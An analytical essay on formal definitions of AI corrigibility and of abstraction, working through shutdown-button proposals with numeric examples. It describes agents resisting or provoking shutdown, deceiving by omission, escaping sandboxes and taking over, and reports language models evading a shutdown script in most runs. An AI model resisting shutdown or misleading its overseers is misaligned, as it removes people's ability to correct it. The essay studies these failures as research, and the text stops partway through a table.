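Researchers usually define corrigibility by listing what a corrigible system does and doesn't do. A reviewer has to check whether the list fits the concept, and then whether the proposed formula satisfies the list. Soares and colleagues wrote the list that most later work starts from, and showed that their own best formula doesn't satisfy it.

### The requirements from 2015

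"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) contains two lists of requirements. In the broad list, which covers corrigible systems in general, a system tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, it tends to repair it or at least report it. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

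The narrow list is only about a shutdown button. The programmers have a utility function $U_N$ for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and another, $U_S$, that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into a single function $U$ that meets these requirements:

1. $U$ gives the agent a reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. $U$ gives it no reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
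3. $U$ gives it no reason to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
4. $U$ gives it a reason to build other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes $U_N$.

Soares and colleagues present these five requirements as a minimum, and say they aren't yet sure what corrigible behavior entails. Suppose a system shuts down whenever someone presses the button, but has encrypted its goals so that nobody can edit them. It can meet all five requirements, because none of them mentions alteration, and it will have the same goals when the programmers restart it. The broad list excludes this system, so a proof about the narrow list doesn't establish corrigibility in the broad sense. Authors can easily leave out a clause when they turn a broad list into a narrow one. Max Harms, an alignment researcher, once pointed out that a later list had omitted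 the clause on manipulation.

### Utility indifference on a small example

The simplest way to combine the two functions is to give the agent its normal utility if nobody presses the button, and a fixed reward $c$ for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the agent can first leave the button alone, obstruct it, or provoke its operators into pressing it. Obstructing or provoking reduces its normal utility by 1 unit. The last four columns of the table give the expected value of each action for three values of $c$ and for a more sophisticated method.

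| First action | Chance of a press | Normal utility if no press | $c=0$ | $c=10$ | $c=20$ | Utility indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 0.4 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 10 |
| Obstruct | 0.1 | 9 | 8.1 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 9 |
| Provoke | 0.9 | 9 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 18.9 | 9 |

If $c$ is 0, the AI obstructs the button, and if $c$ is 20, it provokes its operators. It leaves the button alone only if $c$ is between 7 and 10.2, and this range narrows toward 10 as interfering reduces the AI's normal utility by less. The right value of $c$ also changes with the AI's prospects. If the AI wins a lottery that raises its normal utility to 100, or 99 if it interferes, then with $c = 10$ the expected utility is 64 for leaving the button alone and 90.1 for obstructing it.

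Soares and colleagues therefore adapt a method of Stuart Armstrong's called utility indifference, which adjusts the shutdown reward automatically. If nobody presses the button, $U = U_N$. If somebody does, $U = U_S + f(a)$, where $a$ is the first action and

$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}, a].$$

Suppose $U_S$ is 1 for shutting down and 0 for carrying on. If the AI leaves the button alone, $f = 10 - 1 = 9$. After a press, shutting down is worth $1 + 9 = 10$ and carrying on is worth 9, so the AI shuts down. Before a press, it expects 10 whether or not anyone presses the button, so it has no reason to give up utility to obstruct or provoke a press, as the last column shows. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent never gives up any normal utility to change the probability of a press.

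Utility indifference can still give an agent a reason to cause or prevent shutdown. In the paper's counterexample, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it just watches. It could instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the expected normal utility given no press would be 10. The formula also gives the agent 10 if the button is pressed, so the agent builds the arm. If someone else had already built an arm that presses the button on heads, the agent would remove it, because that would raise its expected utility from 0 to 5.

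The theorem still holds, because it concerns actions that lower the expected normal utility given that the button is not pressed, and the arm raises it. Soares and colleagues warned that this condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. But a reader who saw only the theorem and the word "manipulative" would probably have thought the problem was solved.

The formula does worse on the requirement about other agents. Suppose the AI writes control software for some cranes. Making the cranes stop when someone presses the button lowers normal utility by 0.01, from 10 to 9.99. If someone presses the button and the cranes don't stop, $U_S$ is −1,000. With software that doesn't stop the cranes, $f = 10 + 1{,}000 = 1{,}010$, so the AI gets 10 whether or not someone presses the button. With software that does stop them, it gets 9.99 in both cases. The AI therefore chooses the software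 that doesn't stop the cranes, because $f$ fully offsets the −1,000.

Utility indifference clearly meets only the first of the five requirements, shutting down when someone presses the button. It meets the last in a strange way, since the agent pursues its normal goal as if it were certain that nobody would ever press the button. Soares and colleagues also found a tension between the requirements. An agent that pursues $U_N$ perfectly until someone presses the button won't spend even 0.01 on making cranes stop. If it must instead preserve shutdown at any cost, it may spend all its resources repeatedly checking that it can shut down. The requirements don't specify how much it should spend. They also depend on someone being able to write down $U_S$, though it's hard to say what "shut down" means for an AI halfway through constructing a building.

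They thought counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem with the coin. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* uses this reasoning in a system of two agents that must agree on each action. If they don't agree, the system takes a default action. One agent assumes somebody has intervened to leave the button unpressed, and the other assumes somebody has intervened to press it. If we intervene on the button, the coin still lands heads half the time, so the arm is worth 5 minus the cost of building it, and the first agent has no reason to build it. The second agent can veto cranes that won't stop. A lot depends on the default action. Switching off the motors is a reasonable default for a crane on the ground, but not for one holding a load over a street.

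### The clauses side by side

Carey and Everitt's 2023 definition, shutdown instructability, has three parts, which Aran Nayebi restates in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. *Obedience* means that the system shuts down if the human tells it to. *Vigilance* means that the human tells it to shut down whenever stopping has higher expected utility than continuing, given what the human knows. *Caution* means that shutting down immediately has an expected utility of at least 0. Vigilance is a property of the human, so whether an AI meets the definition can depend on how attentive its overseer is. That is reasonable for a guarantee about outcomes, but the definition was meant to capture a disposition of the AI.

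The philosopher Elliott Thornley's 2024 version is shorter. His agent shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replaces the button with a shutdown request, ties the requirements to particular circumstances, and drops the ban on causing requests.

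| Clause | Soares and colleagues, narrow list | Carey and Everitt | Thornley | Nayebi, many steps | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuts down when told | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In stated circumstances |
| Doesn't prevent the request | Yes | – | Yes | Yes, and doesn't gradually erode control | In stated circumstances |
| Doesn't cause the request | Yes | – | Yes | Never presses the switch | Dropped |
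| Other agents it builds obey | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| Doesn't deceive | Broad list only | – | – | In the utility function only | – |
| Otherwise pursues its goal | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human stops it when they should | – | Yes | – | Assumed for one theorem | – |

Thorstad is assessing arguments for existential risk, so he is interested in circumstances in which the AI's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. A system that refused every request to stop while it emptied people's bank accounts would meet this version of his requirements. That doesn't undermine his argument, but engineers couldn't use this version as a specification. Operators most need a shutdown command when they and the AI disagree about whether its actions are dangerous, and they would then also disagree about whether the requirements apply.

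An experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad discusses, shows that the wording of a clause in a definition can determine whether a real model violates it. They gave thirteen language models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. Three models that are no longer current, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, managed to keep answering problems in 88 to 95 percent of runs. This violates a clause that bans preventing shutdown, but not one that requires obeying requests, because the models had been notified of the shutdown and not asked to allow it. When the prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4.

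Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, applies "corrigible" to goals instead of systems. A goal is corrigible if it gives no incentive for actions that avoid "proper" goal updates or shutdown. This definition covers alteration, which the narrow list leaves out. The difficulty is now in defining "proper", since someone has to say whether an update counts if it comes from a hacker or from an operator whom the AI has misled.

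### An AI that tries to get itself shut down

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down, and a secondary goal of being useful if it can't achieve that. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, with a simple shutdown button between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as the engineers can make it. The inner one is weak enough that an AI with any worrying ability could escape it. For example, the engineers could set up a public website and shut the AI down as soon as it visits the site. An AI that gained unrestricted access to the web could then achieve its primary goal immediately and would have no reason to do anything else.

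This AI violates the 2015 ban on causing shutdown, but Thorstad's requirements allow it. There is a good reason for the ban, because an AI that wants to be shut down but can't reach the button may do harm until someone presses it, like the AI in the example that provoked its operators when $c$ was 20. Conitzer has similar worries about his AI, which might destroy the world to shut itself down, or release other AI systems to make sure it stays off. It might also delay its shutdown while it rearranges the world in favor of its plan.

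Both versions of the clause give the wrong result in simple cases. Suppose an AI with the goal of preventing water pollution finds that its next step will contaminate a reservoir, and asks its operators to switch it off. Most people would call that exemplary, but the 2015 list forbids giving an AI any reason to do it. Suppose instead that Conitzer's AI sets fire to a server room so that someone will switch it off. It obeys requests, doesn't prevent them, and pursues its goal competently, so it meets all of Thorstad's requirements. A better clause would ban causing shutdown *by harm or deception*. That would get both cases right, but someone would have to define harm and deception, whereas a ban on causing shutdown by any means doesn't need those definitions.

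Conitzer also sketches a theorem that people using his method would never create a dangerously capable AI. He assumes that for every dangerous set of abilities there is a lesser set that is enough to escape the inner sandbox, and that people will finish testing an AI that has the lesser set but not the dangerous one before they try anything stronger. He also assumes that this AI will press the button at once, and that people will then stop building stronger systems. The conclusion follows immediately, but two of the assumptions are about how people behave. He calls the assumptions strong and says he states them to show how hard it is to make the setup foolproof.

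### Whether agents can meet Thornley's requirements

Thornley proves that, under six assumptions, an agent that can influence its own shutdown button and prefers either staying on or being off will violate his ban on preventing or causing a press. For example, suppose the probability of a press is 0.5 if the agent leaves the button alone, 0.1 if it tries to prevent a press, and 0.9 if it tries to cause one. If the agent values staying on at 10 and being off at 4, the expected values of these actions are 7, 9.4 and 4.6, so it tries to prevent a press. If it preferred being off, it would try to cause one. Five of the assumptions concern consistent preferences and planning. The sixth is that the agent cares only about the results of manipulating the button, not about the manipulation itself.

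Thorstad objects that the model leaves out the shutdown request. An agent that is asked to shut down learns that continuing may be dangerous. If the request convinces the agent in the example that continuing has a 2 percent chance of losing 1,000 units, staying on is worth $0.98 \times 10 - 0.02 \times 1{,}000 = -10.2$, and the agent prefers to be off. An agent that respects human wishes may also care whether it defied a request, contrary to the sixth assumption. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to.

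The first part of this reply depends on Thorstad's decision to drop a clause. Thornley's theorem implies that an agent that prefers to be off will press its own button, and doing so violates Thornley's requirements but not Thorstad's. The reply also requires the agent to see the request as evidence about something *it* cares about. Soares and colleagues had already described a case where that fails. Programmers build an agent that is uncertain about its utility function and learns what gives humans the most internal satisfaction, and they expect to correct it by complaining. The agent investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better and resists being turned off, because a request to stop drugging people doesn't change its view of what it should be measuring. Thorstad accepts that his opponents could assume that agents are this indifferent to what people want, but he thinks they have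 to defend the assumption.

Thornley's own solution is an agent that has preferences only between histories of the same length, and so doesn't care how long it runs. Carissa Cullen and colleagues train simple agents toward this in grid worlds and score them on two measures. *Neutrality* is the entropy of the history's length, which is highest when every possible length is equally likely. *Usefulness* compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a history of that length. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in two steps, or press a button that delays shutdown by three steps and collect 100. An ordinary agent always presses the button and collects 100 coins. An agent that presses it half the time and otherwise plays perfectly collects 50.5 on average, but gets the maximum score on both measures. Thorstad thinks safety may not require losing these coins, and Cullen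 and colleagues acknowledge that *Usefulness* doesn't measure usefulness in the ordinary sense.

There is also a safety problem, because this agent delays its own shutdown half the time, which is hard to reconcile with a requirement not to prevent shutdown. Defenders of the approach care more about whether an agent will give something up to change its chances of shutdown, and an agent without a preference won't. That criterion is reasonable, but the Neutrality score doesn't directly measure whether an agent meets it.

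### Nayebi's five components

Nayebi claims to have the first implementable framework that meets all the requirements on the narrow list of 2015. In its one-step version, an assistant can act immediately, which disables its off switch, wait for a human to approve the action, or turn itself off. Its utility function is a weighted sum, $\sum \alpha_i U_i$, of five components:

- *Deference*, $U_1$, is 1 if the assistant waits and −1 if it acts or turns itself off.
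- *Switch access*, $U_2$, is 0 minus any change in the probability that the switch works.
- *Truthfulness*, $U_3$, is 1 if everything the assistant says is true and −1 otherwise.
- *Low impact*, $U_4$, is between −1 and 0 and penalizes changes in how well the world serves a set of other goals.
- *Task utility*, $U_5$, is between $-B$ and $B$.

The weights have to be far enough apart that the lower components can't outweigh the higher ones. If $U_4$ is always 0 or −1, the conditions are

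$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > 2B\alpha_5.$$

With $B = 10$, the weights 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy these conditions. Acting without approval then scores at most $-43 + 22 + 10 = -11$, while waiting scores at least $43 - 22 - 21 - 10 = -10$, even if the assistant lies, does damage and fails at its task. The assistant therefore always waits. Nayebi proves that the best policy for such an assistant is to wait, tell the truth, keep its impact as low as possible and, within those limits, maximize its task utility.

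Nayebi's proof convincingly shows that the assistant asks permission and waits for the answer, but it assumes the original requirement, that the agent shut down when told to. In this game, nothing the assistant does can stop the human's "off" from taking effect. The many-step version makes this an explicit rule, so even an assistant that strongly preferred to stay on would shut down.

The formula for switch access is trivial. Nayebi counts a switch as working if waiting and then hearing "off" leads to a state in the *shutdown set*, but he defines that set to include every state that results from waiting and hearing "off". The set therefore includes states in which someone has cut the wire and the assistant keeps running, so every switch counts as working and $U_2$ is always 0. Including only states in which the assistant is really off could repair the definition. The theorem holds either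 way, since the proof doesn't need this component.

Truthfulness rules out lies but still lets the assistant choose which truths to tell. Suppose the assistant gets a task utility of 5 for running a pump and 0 if it is stopped. It can say only that the pump is safe at this speed, or it can add that the pump will drain the neighbor's well. The human approves with probability 0.9 after the first message and 0.2 after the second, so the expected task utilities are 4.5 and 1. The assistant therefore leaves out the well unless the low-impact component rules that out. This omission makes shutdown less likely, and the 2015 ban forbids giving an agent any reason to do that. Nayebi notes that a true message can omit crucial information and relies on the low-impact component to deal with this.

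Soares and colleagues had already rejected this type of design. They argued that if an agent has a reason to mislead its programmers, adding a penalty for deception will make it search for ways to mislead them that don't meet our definition of deception. The omitted well is a mild example of this problem. They compared adding the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a cooling element to counteract the heating coil.

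Nayebi's framework avoids his theorem that no single reward function can meet all the requirements because it assumes that the rewards stay as designed. He presents the separate components as the way around the theorem, but their weighted sum is also a single reward. With the weights above, the assistant can earn at most 75 per step, or 750 in total with a discount factor of 0.9. If it could replace all its later rewards with a constant of 151, as the tampering action in the theorem allows, it would earn 1,359 from the next step on, far outweighing any penalty in the first step.

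### Corrigibility and benefit

Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and net benefit to the human are logically independent. Suppose the assistant's action is worth −2 to the human and shutting down is worth −1. If the assistant asks permission and a careless human approves everything, the human ends up worse off, at −2, even though the assistant was fully corrigible. Suppose instead that the action is worth 0.5 and shutting down is worth 0. An assistant that disables its off switch and acts without asking produces a benefit of 0.5, but it isn't corrigible.

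As these simple examples show, good results aren't evidence that a system would accept correction, and proving that it would doesn't show that it will do any good. Vigilance alone wouldn't solve the problem in the first example. The human would say no and still get −1, because caution also fails there. She would get 0 if shutting down were worth 0. Nayebi adds vigilance and caution as assumptions and proves that his assistant's expected task utility is at least 0. His proof relies on Carey and Everitt's theorem that obedience, vigilance and caution together guarantee this, so it is a clear case of later work using a definition.

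### The theorem for many steps

The multi-step version also requires that every new agent the assistant creates be corrigible, and that no action erode human control more than doing nothing would. Nayebi's theorem allows for errors in learning and planning and bounds the probability that the assistant ever acts without approval, lies, or takes an irreversible step.

The theorem holds only for very short-sighted assistants. The proof requires the margin by which each component outweighs those below it to exceed $2W\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $W = \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$. The margin for low impact is at most $\alpha_4$. But the other conditions on the weights make $W$ more than $4.5\alpha_4$, so we need

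$$\alpha_4 > \frac{9\alpha_4\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

which means that $\gamma$ must be below 0.1. Nayebi puts the limit as high as 1/3, apparently because he raises one weight at a time without counting the effect on the rest. For larger discount factors he suggests clipping the rewards, but clipping them in every step also limits the margins, and for a discount factor of 0.5 or more the condition then can't hold at all. With a discount factor of 0.1, a reward ten steps away counts for one ten-billionth of a reward now. The original worry was about systems that resist shutdown because of what they could achieve later, and a system this short-sighted hardly cares about later.

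Two of the theorem's other conclusions are very weak. One bounds the probability that a "control meter", which runs from 0 (full human control) to 1 (none), ever rises above a level $\lambda$ in $T$ steps. The bound, $e^{-\lambda^2/(2T)}$, is never below 0.6, and it is 0.996 for a level of 0.9 and 100 steps. The other guarantees a net benefit to the human if the expected task utility is at least $B$ on every safe path. But $B$ is also the highest possible task utility, so every safe path would have to reach the maximum, and even then the formula allows no error.

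Nayebi says in the abstract that it is enough to learn each component to a given mean squared error, but the theorems assume that the error stays small in *every* possible history. The mean can be small even if the error in one history is huge, and an optimizer may find that history, as in the earlier example with a million options. Another result, on checking systems for violations within a limited number of steps, has a similar gap. Nayebi defines a system as safe if the probability of a violation is exactly 0. The proposed test, however, estimates this probability from sample runs and passes any system whose estimate is below 1/4, so a system that breaks the rules in a tenth of its runs would usually pass.

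Always asking permission also takes a lot of time. An assistant that takes 500 actions to fix a program would need 500 approvals. Hudson wrote in 2025 that the literature contained no specification of a goal that was both corrigible and competitive with non-corrigible goals. A goal that requires asking about everything may well be corrigible, but it would be hard to make competitive.

### Measuring corrigibility directly

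Some researchers think corrigibility is a single property that a list only approximates, and have tried to measure it. One possible measure is the largest possible mutual information between the human's present policy and the AI's policy at some later time, which shows how much the human can influence what the AI becomes. If the human wants the AI either to continue or to stop, and the AI always complies, the measure is 1 bit. If the AI ignores the human, it is 0. But it is also 1 bit if the AI always does the opposite of what the human wants, because the AI's behavior can still be predicted perfectly from the human's wishes. The measure therefore also needs a condition on the direction of the influence.

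Harms started from an intuition about what the clauses have in common. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose building AI systems whose overriding objective is to empower designated humans to guide, correct and control them. On this view, obeying a shutdown command, reporting a broken button and not lying all follow from one aim. Harms also built a formal measure of corrigibility. He thought it gave a better solution to the toy shutdown-button problem than any he had seen elsewhere, but wrote that it almost certainly didn't capture what he meant by corrigibility.

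He later concluded, after discussions with several other researchers including Wentworth, that the measure has serious flaws. It gives an agent an incentive to ruin the universe, partly by becoming incorrigible and taking over the Earth. A much cruder measure shows how rewarding "empowerment" can go wrong. Suppose we define a person's power as the difference, by her own standards, between what happens when she asks for what she wants and what happens when she asks for something else. Tea is worth 10 to her and coffee is worth 8. An AI that brings whatever she asks for gives her 2 units of power. An AI that brings tea when she asks for tea but burns down the house when she asks for coffee, an outcome worth −1,000 to her, gives her 1,010.

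Harms treated his measure as a guess to test against the concept of corrigibility, which he still thought more important than any formula for it. He had warned that an explicit measure can keep people from noticing similar but better concepts. His measure handled the shutdown button despite its flaw, which is a reason for caution about every proposal here that has been tested only on that problem.

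## Definitions of abstraction

The definitions of corrigibility assume that an AI's model of the world contains something corresponding to "operator", "button" and "shut down". Whether this is true depends on how a person's abstractions relate to the AI's. Definitions of abstraction try to formalize the idea of a summary of one part of the world that keeps the information relevant to other parts and drops the rest.

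Wentworth's example is a brick wall. Its rough height affects whether a tall visitor bumps his head on the ceiling, whether a bookcase fits, and whether the neighbor's garden is in shade. Whether it has an odd or even number of rows affects almost nothing beyond the wall, because noise soon obscures the difference. Suppose someone estimates the height of a 40-row wall from its shadow, with a typical error of two rows. She gets the height right to within about 5 percent, but she learns practically nothing about whether the number of rows is even.

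One reader objected that an abstraction can't simply be whatever information is available far away. If we photographed a single brick in a wall with an electron microscope and buried the hard drive on the moon, most of the information about the wall that exists far from it would be on that drive, but it wouldn't help anyone choose a ladder. Wentworth replied that the test is how many different places have the information. You can learn something about the wall's height from the lawn next door, from down the street, or by standing a sofa on its end indoors, while the microscopic details of the brick are only on the drive.

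The reader also asked how to tell missing information from information we can't extract, since a very capable AI might trace effects of the odd row in many places. Wentworth answered that in chaotic systems, such as the air around the wall, any uncertainty about the starting conditions quickly wipes out most of the information for everyone. This is a good answer for air, but it doesn't cover every system.

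### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this idea into a definition. A latent is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations without being one of them, such as the unknown bias of a die that someone rolls many times. Suppose we have divided the observations into two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$. A latent $\Lambda$ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

1. Mediation: $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $\Lambda$.
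2. Redundancy: each part on its own is enough to work out $\Lambda$.

For a gas at equilibrium in a closed container, the parts could be two well-separated regions, and the latent could be the temperature. We can measure the temperature in either region, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing about the exact motions of the molecules in one region from those in the other.

The conditions rarely hold exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure how far a latent misses each one. For two parts, the errors are

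$$I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) \quad\text{and}\quad H(\Lambda \mid X_j).$$

The first is the number of bits the parts still share once we know $\Lambda$, and the second is the average uncertainty about $\Lambda$ that remains after seeing part $j$.

In a simple example, each of the two parts contains an exact copy of the same fair random bit $B$ and its own separate coin toss, so $X_1 = (B, C_1)$ and $X_2 = (B, C_2)$. The table shows three candidate latents.

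| Latent | Bits the parts still share | Uncertainty after seeing $X_1$ | Uncertainty after seeing $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $B$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $B$ and $C_1$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A constant | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only the shared bit meets both conditions. Mediation rules out summaries that omit something the parts share, and redundancy rules out those that include a private detail. Together, the two conditions match the informal idea well in this case.

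### Translating between two models

The main argument for the definition is a theorem about translation. Alice and Bob each have a model of the same two parts of the world. Their models make the same predictions about those parts, and each uses a latent variable to explain everything the parts have in common, but the two latents may be quite different. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

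Half of the proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Once the value of Bob's latent is fixed, the two parts are independent. By redundancy, Alice can compute her latent from either part alone and must get the same answer both ways. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so fixing Bob's latent also fixes Alice's.

For the other half, Wentworth and Lorell note that Bob may use $X_1$ itself as his latent, since the parts are trivially independent once $X_1$ is known. Alice's latent must then be a function of $X_1$. By the same argument, it must also be a function of $X_2$, and together these give the redundancy condition. It also follows that any two natural latents for the same parts determine each other.

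This is the kind of argument Wentworth asks for, because it starts from a purpose and leaves only one possible definition. But the requirement is very demanding, because it has to hold even for a Bob whose only concept for explaining the weather in two towns is the complete weather record of one of them. If we allowed only Bobs with more sensible concepts, Alice might be able to translate latents that aren't natural.

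The assumption about predictions also matters if Bob is an AI system. Wentworth and Lorell need agreement only about the two parts, not the whole world. But developers worry most about systems that understand the world much better than they do, and such a system may well predict the two parts better too, in which case the theorem doesn't apply as stated.

### Noisy copies

Now suppose each part is a copy of $B$ that comes out wrong 10 percent of the time, independently, and drop the private coins. Given $B$, the copies are still independent. But after seeing one copy, the remaining uncertainty about $B$ is

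$$0.1 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.1} + 0.9 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.9} \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}.$$

| Latent | Bits the copies still share | Uncertainty after seeing one copy (the less informative one) |
|---|---|---|
| $B$ | 0 | 0.47 |
| The first copy | 0 | 0.68 |
| A constant | 0.32 | 0 |

If we judge a latent by the larger of its two errors, the constant does best, even though it summarizes nothing and most people would say that $B$ is what the copies have in common.

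The translation theorem has an approximate version. If Bob's latent makes the parts exactly independent, the uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's is at most twice her redundancy error. For the noisy bit, this bound is 0.94 bits. But $B$ has only 1 bit of uncertainty to begin with, so Alice learns almost nothing from this guarantee.

Larger parts make the guarantee stronger. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many observations, for instance by treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two parts of 500. If each part contains three noisy copies of $B$ instead of one, the uncertainty after seeing one part falls to 0.14 bits. With nine copies, it falls to 0.005 bits, and the guarantee is strong.

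Grouping doesn't work as well for quantities that vary continuously. Wentworth and Lorell informally give the bias of a die as an example of an approximately natural latent, but by their formula its redundancy error is infinite. The bias is a real number, so specifying it exactly takes infinitely many bits, and 500 rolls determine only its first digit or two.

An obvious fix is to round the number. If a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each of the two parts is a batch of 1,000 tosses, the batches share about 3.9 bits of information. The table shows the errors for three summaries of the first batch.

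| Summary of the first batch | Bits the batches still share | Uncertainty after seeing the second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Whether heads or tails came up more often | 2.9 | 0.06 |
| Share of heads, in ten equal ranges | 1.0 | 0.44 |
| Exact number of heads | 0 | 6.1 |

Wentworth and Lorell calculate the 0.06 themselves to illustrate their theorem about translation. But that summary leaves out most of what the batches have in common. A finer summary leaves out less, but the second batch determines it less well. More tosses don't remove this tradeoff. With a million tosses in each batch and about 300 ranges, the two errors are nearly the same as with 1,000 tosses and ten ranges.

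The errors shrink only relative to the summary, which now carries about 8.2 bits instead of 3.3. An uncertainty of 0.44 bits is about 5% of the larger summary and 13% of the smaller one. So whether the bias of a coin is "approximately natural" depends on whether we measure the errors in bits, as the definition does, or as a share of the summary's information. The same question arises for temperature, the standard example.

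### The critics of 2023

In 2023, Nate Soares, who had pursued a similar idea at MIRI, reviewed Wentworth's earlier work on abstraction. He shared Wentworth's hope that concepts like "tree" and "window" are somewhat like the energy of a gas, so that even a superintelligence might use them. If you know the starting conditions of a gas only roughly, then after a long time the best prediction anyone can make about a single molecule depends only on the average energy. Being a bit cleverer doesn't improve the prediction; only a perfect simulation would.

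Soares didn't think the mathematics supported this hope. The theorem he examined starts with infinitely many variables. One repeatedly picks a variable and redraws its value from its probability distribution given all the others. The abstraction is whatever this process never changes. Wentworth claimed that once we know the abstraction, we can learn nothing more about any finite amount of information in the system from variables far enough along any sequence. Soares found a counterexample in which the sequence repeats a single variable, and Wentworth answered that the variables must all be different. Soares then pointed out that the theorem works only with infinitely many variables, and there are only finitely many windows.

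In the noisy bit example, redrawing infinitely many noisy copies of $B$ one at a time never changes the majority value, so the definition correctly gives $B$ as the abstraction. With a million copies, the majority will eventually flip, though only after an extremely long time, so nothing is strictly conserved and the definition gives no abstraction. Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 definition handles this case much better because it applies to finitely many copies, with an error that falls quickly as their number grows.

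Soares also worried that the idea might be circular. If the concept "window" is what you can infer about one window by looking at all the others, you must already know which things are windows. He recommended a more thorough critique by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner over his own, because he thought it located the problems in the mathematics more precisely.

### Choosing the parts

The worry about circularity also applies to the 2025 definition, because someone has to choose the parts. The hard drive on the moon is a good test case. Let $h$ be a bit that encodes whether the wall is high and $d$ a bit that encodes some detail of a brick. The wall contains both, its shadow reveals $h$, and the drive stores $d$.

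The natural latent is $h$ if the parts are the wall and its shadow, and $d$ if they are the wall and the drive. If all three are parts, there is no natural latent, so adding the drive, which is irrelevant to height, stops height from being an abstraction. This happens because $h$ and $d$ are independent. Anything we could recover from both the shadow and the drive must therefore be a constant, and a constant doesn't explain what the wall shares with either of them.

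Wentworth's informal answer about the drive was that height is available in *many* places. The formal definition is stricter and requires it to be available in *every* part. Wentworth and Lorell say that natural latents don't always exist, and that Alice and Bob must agree on the parts. Two people discussing a wall can easily agree on them, but if a developer wants to find the concept "diamond" in an unfamiliar model of the world, choosing the parts may be much of the work.

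The definition also places no limit on the computation needed to find a latent. In the earlier example of two hashes, one of a random 256-bit number $X$ and one of $X + 1$, $X$ determines both hashes, so it meets the first condition exactly. Either hash leaves less than 1 bit of uncertainty about $X$ on average, so $X$ is very nearly a natural latent under the definition. Yet nobody who sees the hashes can find $X$, so no realistic mind would use it as a concept. If the definition is meant to pick out summaries that different minds will come to share, this is a false positive.

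For the same reason, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. Bob's latent may determine Alice's through a function that nobody can compute or find. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge part of this when they say the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

Wentworth and Lorell also offer evidence that important concepts generally *are* natural latents. They argue that babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things a word might mean. They add that neural networks seem to contain many concepts people can recognize, and that engineers can often merge parts of different networks. One critic, who accepts the mathematics, replies that today's networks all learn from photographs, text and code that people made, at the scale at which people live, so the networks might agree because they share data rather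 than because the world has only one good set of concepts. This objection seems right about the networks but is less convincing about gases, where the argument from chaos doesn't depend on who is observing.

### Causal abstraction

Natural latents summarize the world. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks need a different kind of abstraction, a simple algorithm that summarizes what a network does. Many algorithms can give the same answers as the network, so *causal abstraction* also requires the algorithm and the network to respond in the same way to interventions on their internal states. Jørgensen and colleagues used the same idea to decide when a group counts as one agent.

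Suppose a network has been trained to detect whether two coins show the same side. The proposed algorithm stores the first coin and then compares it with the second. To test this, we run the network on heads–heads, but replace the activations that supposedly store the first coin with those from a run on tails–heads. If the network implements the algorithm, it should now compare tails with heads and output "different". The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

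Knowing what to swap is difficult because a network rarely uses a single neuron for a single variable. Researchers therefore first apply an *alignment map*, a reversible function that expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. They assign some of these coordinates to the variable, swap their values, and convert back. Most researchers use linear maps, which in practice amount to rotating the coordinate axes. This choice relies on the *linear representation hypothesis*, that networks store each feature along certain directions in activation space. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

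### When any map is allowed

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without such a restriction the definition is trivial, because under mild conditions any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The swaps in their theorem use only values that some input or an earlier swap can produce, as do the swaps researchers make when they run the test.

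The network with the coins shows how the proof works. Label its internal states for the four possible inputs 1 to 4, and let the map give each state two coordinates:

| Input | Coordinates |
|---|---|
| heads–heads | (1, 1) |
| heads–tails | (2, 2) |
| tails–heads | (3, 3) |
| tails–tails | (4, 4) |

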